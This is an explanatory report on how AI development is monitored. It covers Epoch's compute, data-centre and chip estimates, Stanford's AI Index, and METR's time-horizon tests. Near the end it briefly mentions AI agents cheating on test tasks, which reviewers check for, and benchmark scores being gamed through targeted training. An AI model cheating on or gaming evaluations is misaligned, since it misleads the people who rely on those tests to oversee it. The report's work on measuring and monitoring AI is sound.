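# Who monitors AI development and deployment, and which gaps only a national government can fill

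## What monitoring AI means and what early surveys found

Monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) means repeatedly collecting information, in the same form each time, about how developers build AI systems, what the systems can do, who uses them and what effects they have. Universities, non-profit groups, investors, companies and intergovernmental bodies all do some of this. For example, the European Commission launched a monitoring service called AI Watch in December 2018.

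Two texts frame the question of what national governments might add to AI monitoring. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own monitoring systems. For *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), Elliot Jones and others at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, surveyed existing monitors and looked for what they missed.

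### Measurement, monitoring and the comparison with inflation

Whittlestone and Clark take measurement to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, so even a rough estimate counts if it leaves people less uncertain. They treat stating the question as the first step of any measurement exercise. Monitoring means continuing the same measurement over time. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that the results must be in a common format, because otherwise nobody can tell a change in the world from a change in the method.

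Both texts use economic statistics as a model for monitoring AI. Statisticians combine thousands of prices into one inflation figure, which governments use to set policy and the public uses to understand the economy. Whittlestone and Clark also point to traffic counts in road planning and to health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The comparison explains the purpose of monitoring well but understates the difficulty. Anyone can check the prices in a shop, whereas much of the important information about an AI model is held inside a company. Experts also don't agree on what to measure. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute found no consistent tests for bias or fairness and no standard way for companies to report the likely effects of their systems on people.

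Tests of face recognition show the difference between measuring AI systems and monitoring them. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from several companies and found that they worked less consistently for people of some genders and skin types. IBM changed its product in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred such systems and found significant gaps between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark class both exercises as periodic audits. Monitoring, in their sense, would mean running such tests continually, which they want because developers keep updating their systems with new data, and a system that passes a test may behave differently months later.

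### What there is to track

The Ada Lovelace Institute sorted the things a government could track into five groups:

- inputs, such as data, hardware, energy, knowledge and time
- properties of the data and the model, such as who developed it and where, its size, its cost, and whether it handles text, images or sound
- development processes, such as the tests that the developer ran, their results, and any ethics committee or safety checklist
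- outputs and outcomes, such as the number of users, revenue, and documented accidents and misuse
- side effects (economists call them externalities), such as environmental damage, lost privacy, and the decay of skills among users

Outsiders can see some of these far better than others. Accidents may reach the newspapers, but a model's size usually becomes known only if its developer publishes it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving the model's size, hardware, training compute and method of assembling the training data out of the technical report. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that a company can have good reasons to withhold such details, such as stopping rivals from copying the model or slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, but objected that this leaves the decision to the company alone.

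A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label moves to newer models as the field advances. General-purpose models can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, covers only risks that arise at the frontier.

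Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Language models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so monitors who know where the most compute is being used can guess who will produce the next powerful system. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged compute much easier to monitor than data or talent, but warned that more efficient training or more specialised models could weaken the link between compute and capability.

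Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Customers have no access to the model at this stage, and neither does anyone who tests only products on sale. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its output, are public, so anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can examine such a model closely, but the developer cannot fully track who is using it or for what.

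### The proposal of 2021 and its predictions

Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments' usual way of learning about AI, convening experts when a problem appeared, was too slow and haphazard. Yet the field already published many research papers, datasets, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They argued that a government following the scores in image and speaker recognition could have foreseen commercial use and looked into bias before the products spread.

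Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to gather such material routinely and to do the core of the work themselves. Universities and companies could take on parts of it under contract, but officials would set the questions and the government would keep the main datasets and search tools. They expected this arrangement to produce results that fit policy decisions better, and to leave the state with tools it could reuse when the questions changed and staff who understood the technology. They opposed leaving the task to outsiders partly because a think tank's project may last only a few years, while a function that the law assigns to a public body is more likely to survive.

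The plan started small, with eight possible pilot projects. These included competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, a national record of harms from AI, and a survey of who controls the talent, computing and data that AI progress depends on. Whittlestone and Clark said the plan was most likely to fail by creating a new measurement office that produces figures no policymaker has asked for.

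If governments did nothing, they predicted "some version" of three developments over the coming years:

- companies would take advantage of the lack of measurement to deploy technology that harms third parties, and governments would have no tools to respond
- the gap between what companies know and what governments know would widen, new deployments would catch policymakers by surprise, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow
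- others would fill the gap, most likely monitors that the private sector pays for and that serve narrow commercial interests

These predictions are hard to score because they give no dates or thresholds, and "some version" could cover many outcomes. They are better read as a description of the mechanism that worried Whittlestone and Clark, in which ignorance leads to surprise and then to bad law.

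In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would study what is commercially available and would seek no more than "the information a standard customer could expect to get". They expressly did not propose privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Clark's employer was one of the companies that such monitoring would cover. The limit is in tension with a later passage of the paper, which says industry might share confidential information with government about emerging security threats. It also restricts what governments could learn. With a customer's access, a government can test a released model as often as it likes, but it cannot observe internal deployment or a model still in training. It can estimate training compute only while developers keep publishing the details, and a leading company can stop doing so quickly, as the GPT-4 report showed.

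### Seven monitors in 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed seven initiatives with support from the British government's digital department, but the conclusions were its own. It did not claim the survey was complete. The survey's entry for the Compute Index repeats several points that belong to Epoch, so the table below lists them under Epoch.

| Monitor | Run by | Updates in 2023 | What it tracked | Main strength | Main weakness |
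|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Venture capitalists Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth | Yearly | The year's main developments, as the two chose them | Broad and readable | Dates quickly; may lean towards industry's concerns |
| State of AI Report Compute Index | Benaich and Hogarth | About monthly, with lapses | Stocks of AI chips; chips named in research papers | Compares public and private access to computing | Sees only declared chips; narrow |
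| AI Index | Stanford University | Yearly | Research, benchmarks, investment, jobs, legislation | Publishes its raw data and methods | Dates quickly |
| Epoch's model database | Epoch, a non-profit research group | Continuous | Size, data, compute and cost of over 500 models since 1950 | Standard data, so trends show | Misses unreleased models; fills gaps with estimates |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | As reports arrive | Publicly reported failures and harms | An open, structured record | Favours conspicuous failures over small, common ones |
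| Metaculus | A public benefit corporation | Continuous | Pooled forecasts about AI from members of the public | A sharp move signals fresh information | Few forecasters on some questions; expertise unclear |
| AI Watch | European Commission | Yearly index, irregular reports | AI research, industry, investment and policy, mainly in Europe | Designed for policymakers | Little outside Europe; dashboards not live |

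These verdicts are informed judgements based on published literature. The Institute did not, for instance, check Epoch's estimates against companies' own records. One verdict, however, rested on a 2021 analysis that tested Metaculus forecasts against outcomes. It found that forecasters expected AI developments sooner than they came and were overconfident in their numerical forecasts.

All seven monitors share a weakness: they depend largely on what others make public. When a developer publishes nothing about a model, Epoch can only estimate, and when no newspaper or user reports a failure, the AI Incident Database has nothing to record. Several of the monitors also use benchmark scores, which can be high because the test questions were in a system's training data. Even without that problem, a score is little evidence of a system's effects on society. In a report for *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed,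 Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020) had already argued that developers were chasing records on narrow tasks with ever more data and computing, which left policymakers with no way to judge what AI could do.

The survey also bears on the third prediction from 2021. Only two of the seven initiatives came from investors, and the same two men ran both. Stanford, two non-profits, a company with a stated public purpose and the European Commission ran the others. By 2023, private monitors had filled much of the gap, but most were not the commercial kind that Whittlestone and Clark had feared. This conclusion is tentative because the survey does not list the monitors' funders.

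The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from these gaps that government, unlike private monitors, can compel disclosure by law and be trusted by companies with commercial secrets. It suggested that the British government ask to be notified whenever an organisation plans a large training run. This goes well beyond the access a customer has, and is the main change of position between the two texts. The Institute conceded one large limit: Britain's powers mostly stop at its borders, while many frontier capabilities come from companies elsewhere.

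Later work focused more on effects. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed linking records of how businesses build models into products, how people use those products, and which incidents and impacts follow. Each kind of record is of limited use alone. For example, when reports of a harm increase, it takes figures on use to tell whether the product is causing harm more often or is just being used more. Progress in practice has been slower. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking governments to invest in shared metrics and continuous monitoring for AI in public services, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

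### Five yardsticks

The strengths and weaknesses in the survey can be summarized as five questions to ask about any monitor. A monitor that does well on one may still do badly on the others, and some are hard to satisfy together, since figures produced quickly are often rough.

Coverage is the share of relevant cases that a monitor sees. A database of published models can miss a model that its developer uses only in-house, even if every entry is accurate.

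Accuracy is how close the information is to the truth. If a company does not publish its training compute, an outside estimate may be the best available figure and still be far from the true value.

Timeliness is how soon an event appears in the record after it happens. A model released the week after a yearly report may not be included until the next one, almost a year later, and newer models may have overtaken it by then.

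Monitoring is independent when the people doing it have no stake in the result. An investor who reviews the AI industry may hold shares in the companies it covers, and a developer that tests its own model has a stake in the score.

Continuity is whether a monitor will still exist, and use the same methods, in five years. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put Papers with Code, a free website that matched machine-learning papers to their software and ranked the results, first among the main sources for AI Watch's tracking of AI progress. They warned in the same document that many such initiatives "are soon discontinued". Meta, which had acquired the site, closed it without notice in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a site that hopes to replace it. The rankings disappeared, although the underlying data remain public, as Coursera notes. In *Reviving Papers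 with Code*, a forum thread of June 2026, the Hugging Face engineer nielz_r wrote that he was rebuilding the site with AI agents that read the papers and compile the rankings.

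## Datasets built from public documents, satellite images and estimates

When a developer does not publish how it trained a model, outsiders can use other evidence, such as the company's statements about earlier models, the chips it bought, the buildings it rents and the model's test scores. Epoch AI, the non-profit research group whose model database was among the seven monitors of 2023, does much of this work in public. It now runs separate databases of models, data centres and chips. Other monitors, including Stanford's AI Index, copy from these databases, so an error at Epoch can appear in several sources that look independent.

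### How a model gets into Epoch's database

Epoch AI's database held just over 500 models in 2023. *Inclusion*, which sets out Epoch AI's rules for entry, lists 3,545 as of 13 June 2026, while another Epoch AI count is 3,731. To be included, a model must be shown to exist by reliable documents, learn from data, and have been trained, which excludes purely theoretical designs.

Staff then label a model as notable if it has many citations, was expensive to train, has over a million monthly users, was the best at some task when it appeared, or has comparable historical importance. About 30% of the entries have this label.

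Epoch AI runs an automated Google search for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand from news, company announcements and papers, according to its *AI Models*. A prominent model usually appears within days or weeks, but an obscure one can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, and thinner for specialised fields such as audio and for smaller models. In its projections of model numbers, Epoch AI warned that at 10²³ FLOP, well below today's frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times its figure.

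A model can be in the database even if little is known about it. The table below shows how many of the 3,731 entries have a value for each item. Parameters are a model's weights, and utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves.

| Item | Entries with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3,656 | 98% |
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
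| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The gaps are unlikely to be random. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, searched the documentation of 3,876 leading models for signs of the chips used in training and found none for at least 40% of them (*AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). The technical documents of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, do not mention Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports widely describe DeepSeek as training on them. Some other disclosures exist only in Chinese. A dataset built from documents will therefore tend to undercount Huawei's chips.

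### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer states its training compute, Epoch copies the number. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it with one of two formulas. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains both with worked examples.

The first formula counts the arithmetic that the training must have involved:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, a model of the standard design does roughly two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust every parameter. This takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to the six in the formula. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens are counted each time.

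Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Meta may well have used the same formula, so the match confirms that outsiders can reproduce a company's figure from two published numbers, but it does not check the estimate against a direct measurement.

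Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. The formula has to use that smaller number, so outsiders cannot apply it if the developer announces only the model's total size.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Estimates of training compute need to include utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large runs. Peak speed depends on the number format, since a chip can do more operations per second on less precise numbers.

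Epoch AI did the calculation both ways for Llama 2-70B, an earlier Meta model. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, this comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The first formula, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³. The two results differ by about 9%, which is close for methods that share no inputs.

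However, the hardware result depends on the assumed 40%. At 30% it would be 5.8 × 10²³, and at 50% it would be 9.7 × 10²³. This is why Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. A missing number format can cause a larger error. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one chip running for one week but not the format, and that omission alone could change the result by a factor of four.

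### Estimates for models whose figures are secret

Epoch grades its entries by how far the true value could plausibly be from the recorded one. The grades are meant as 90% confidence intervals, so the true value should fall inside the range nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Possible error in either direction | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | about 10 |
| Likely | 10 times | 100 |
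| Speculative | 31 times | about 1,000 |

GPT-4 is in the speculative group. OpenAI withheld the model's details, so Epoch relied on second-hand reports of its training time and hardware.

Moderate uncertainty about a model's size and training data produces much greater uncertainty about its training compute. Suppose outsiders believe a secret model uses between 200 billion and 2 trillion parameters per token, and that its developer trained it on between 10 trillion and 50 trillion tokens. The formula multiplies these two numbers, so the estimate runs from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 50-fold range.

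When almost nothing is known about a model's training, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from benchmark scores. Staff use models whose compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark relating score to compute. They then use these curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's scores. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch used this method to put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵, marked as low precision. If the error were as large as the speculative grade allows, the true figure could be from about 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶, and it would be unclear whether the model exceeds the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵.

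This method also overestimates a model's compute if the company has found a way to get better scores from the same amount. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. It warns researchers not to use the estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the argument would be circular.

The evidence for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is also indirect. Epoch AI estimated that the model took 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips, based on known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much the company had scaled up. Epoch's other figures, such as 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and a cost of $490 million, depend on the same assumption, so they are less precise than they appear.

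For the closed frontier models of 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of training compute with a documented method, only informal calculations. One, posted on the forum LessWrong under *My picture of the present in AI*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumed 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. Halving the assumed training time would halve the estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure for a model it calls "probably Mythos 5". The agreement is weak evidence, since neither calculation starts from a figure that Anthropic disclosed and one may repeat the other.

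Even a perfect estimate would cover only the final training run, which can make a developer seem to be slowing down when its total compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that GPT-5's final run was smaller than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, but that the total compute behind it, including experiments, was probably larger. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

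### Data centres seen from above

A company can keep a model's parameter count secret much more easily than a data centre the size of several football pitches. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched a public database of large AI data centres.

Epoch AI's staff hear of a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres. When the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, staff searched Madison County, found a large area of cleared land with new buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

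The cooling equipment is what allows them to estimate the computing inside. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and the cooling has to remove it. Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity varies with the number and size of the fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

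IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead accounts for lighting and power supplies, which also give off heat. Staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to almost the same figure.

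Epoch then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For example, an Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch's allowances for the rest of the server and the building's other computing equipment raise that to about 1,450 watts, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold roughly 69,000 H100s. Epoch often does not know which chips a site contains, so it infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

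Researchers can check estimates against permits and power data. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute, and the application usually lists the number and capacity of the generators. Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest new sites increasingly have much less than they would need to run at full power. Grid operators' announcements of new demand are also useful. For one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

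Epoch's stated error is fairly small. It says that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the errors were larger at first and Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data, as it acknowledges in a note. A fairer test would use sites left out of the adjustment. Epoch has also made at least one large mistake, at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where its staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

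By late 2026 the database covered nearly a hundred sites. For 96 of them, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the most power, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had the most computing capacity because its chips do more operations per watt.

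Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of that interval comes from uncertainty about total capacity, for which Epoch relies on its own estimates of chip sales. The missing sites include many below 100 megawatts, those in places where local authorities publish no permits, and Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

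Coverage outside the United States is improving. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Other groups would find it hard to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch has published its calculations but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, sells a similar model to companies.

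### Chips counted from sales figures

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, but those with shareholders have to publish their revenue. Epoch therefore divides money by price. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the steps in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales are:

1. take the revenue from computing products that Nvidia reports every quarter
2. split it between chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say when they present the results
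3. divide each part by an estimated average price, taken from press reports and analysts

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said how many chips the company shipped outside China up to October 2025, which allows a test of this method. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Epoch estimated 4.3 million and Huang said 4 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, Epoch estimated 2.54 million and Huang said 3 million, so the estimate was about 15% too low. Epoch suggests that it may have assumed too high a price or assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, but it has not resolved the difference. An error of 15% is tolerable for most policy questions, but the test covers only the company with the best data.

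The evidence for the other makers is less direct. Google does not report how many of its own TPU chips it buys, so Epoch AI infers the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates. According to Epoch's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound. Epoch is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

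Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Chip makers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already installed and running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch also reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But peak speed is only part of what makes a chip useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when memory and the connections between chips were also counted, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that counting H100-equivalents understates how fast companies' ability to deploy AI agents is growing.

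Sales figures show who bought a chip but not always where it went. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch looked for signs of smuggling in trade statistics. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. A customs service could inspect the shipments to check, but Epoch cannot.

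### Who uses the chips, and for what

A data centre's size reveals little about its use, because the same chips can train a new model, run thousands of small experiments or answer customers' questions, and all three look alike from above. The user is also often a different company from the owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, and the contract for a particular building is often secret. In its list of record-breaking sites, Epoch AI gives SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a direct competitor, as the user.

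*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives Epoch's first estimates of who uses the chips. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
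| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were running. So even a complete map of the world's AI data centres would mostly show computing that doesn't belong to these five developers.

The intervals are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because outsiders cannot tell how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over time: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Estimates also depend on whether they count the chips a cloud company uses to run a developer's models in its own products, which can change the result by around 10–25%, according to Epoch AI's *AI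 Chip Users Documentation*.

Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half to serve customers. Satellite images would look the same if it moved a large share from one use to the other. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could also run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time, or use the same chips for a single much larger one. A government that wants warning of a new and more capable model mostly needs to know which of these the developer is doing, and only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider can provide that information.

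### Stanford's AI Index as a compilation

Many officials will first see Epoch's numbers in Stanford's yearly AI Index, which mostly compiles data from other organizations. The 2026 edition takes data on notable models from Epoch, figures on business adoption from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, and figures on demand for AI skills from firms that collect job advertisements. Recent editions have also used investment totals from the data company Quid and incident counts from the AI Incident Database. Stanford's own team contributes other material, such as counts of AI laws in many countries.

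The Index is useful as a compilation, but it cannot be more accurate than the data it compiles. When it gives the same number of models as Epoch, both figures come from one source. The organizations that supply its data also have different interests. McKinsey, for instance, surveys AI adoption and sells advice on it.

The 2026 edition found that 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 (84%) came without their training code, the software used to train them. Outsiders cannot repeat or fully check the training without it. A model that lacks public training code can still be open in other ways, so 84% is not the share of models that were closed. Epoch AI's records, for example, list Llama 2-70B's training code as unreleased, but the model has downloadable weights and a detailed technical report. Estimates of training compute depend far more on the numbers of parameters and tokens than on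 the code. The Index also covers the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate Stanford-led project that scores companies on a much longer list of disclosures.

The count of 95 depends on Epoch's definition of a notable model, which is not fixed. One of Epoch's descriptions sets the citation threshold at 1,000 and another at 5,000. A model can also qualify if it cost at least $1 million to train or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, that threshold is now at least $4.9 million, and some models that would have qualified on cost a few years ago no longer do. Epoch also defines "frontier model" in two ways, as the top five models by training compute at release in one place and the top ten in another. A fall in the yearly count of notable models could therefore come from a stricter rule, so comparing editions of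 the AI Index requires checking which rule applied.

### Closures, changes of hands and funding

The loss of one free service can affect others that rely on it. Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025, but Epoch's description of its model database still lists the site as a source. Epoch also uses leading scores on recognised benchmarks to decide which models are notable. Without the site's central ranking, its staff have to gather more of those scores themselves.

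Ian Hogarth, one of the two investors who founded the State of AI Report, left in 2023 to lead the British government's new AI taskforce. Nathan Benaich and his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, now produce the report. Air Street invests in AI companies, so the old concern about independence remains, and the report now depends more on one person.

A tracker can also go out of date without being shut down. Epoch AI last updated its database of over 500 clusters of AI chips in March 2026, but it updated its newer database of data centres in late November. Moving staff to the better method is sensible, but it leaves anyone who built an analysis on the older database without newer figures.

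Epoch lets anyone use its data for free, with credit. It also sells custom research and advice, and advertises that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work, so the companies whose computing it estimates are among its possible customers. There is no sign that this has affected its figures, and its published methods would make a crude distortion fairly easy to spot. SemiAnalysis charges for its data, so it does not need grants or donations, but governments and researchers who cannot pay do not see its full results.

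The free trackers also rely partly on the paid ones. Epoch's estimates of Nvidia's prices repeatedly use figures that SemiAnalysis has made public, and its estimates for Huawei come entirely from outside analysts. Epoch's best check on the number of chips was a remark by Nvidia's chief executive. None of these sources is obliged to keep publishing. If they stopped, Epoch could keep using the same formulas, but its error ranges would grow.

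## Independent tests of AI models

The size of a training run suggests how capable a model may be, but finding out what the model can do requires running it on tasks and scoring the results. Many groups do this once, when a model comes out. Testing becomes monitoring when one group gives the same tasks to successive models and scores them the same way. The best-known series of this kind is the time horizon published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Public institutes in several countries also run their own tests, often before a model's release.

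### How METR measures a time horizon

If a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 40% on another, the second is harder, but the scores do not show by how much. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

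METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its results, describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. The easiest take a person a few seconds and the hardest many hours. One of them, which the newsletter Understanding AI describes, is to speed up a Python tool for backtesting.
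2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. The model attempts each task six times, inside software that lets it run commands and see the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
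4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the time at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task and 80% on a 30-minute task. METR also publishes each model's 80% horizon, which in this example would be 30 minutes.

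The time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, though people often misread it as the time an AI agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success at the horizon averages 50%, but the rate varies by task. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

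The human times also come from people new to the problem. A programmer who already knows the code would often need less time, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

### The series and its ceiling

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current version of the test. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times between two models that METR added thirteen months apart. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the 2026 version found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

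The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR has few tasks that long. A tester needs enough shorter and longer tasks to locate the length at which a model fails half the time. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR already called the larger set "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

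Because the test has so few long tasks, small decisions have large effects. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that restrains extreme results. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objected to an earlier version of the test, in which only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, so one or two more successes raised a model's horizon significantly. It added that AI companies deliberately train their models on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which make up most of those tasks. If so, the horizon may rise faster than models' ability in work that companies train them for less.

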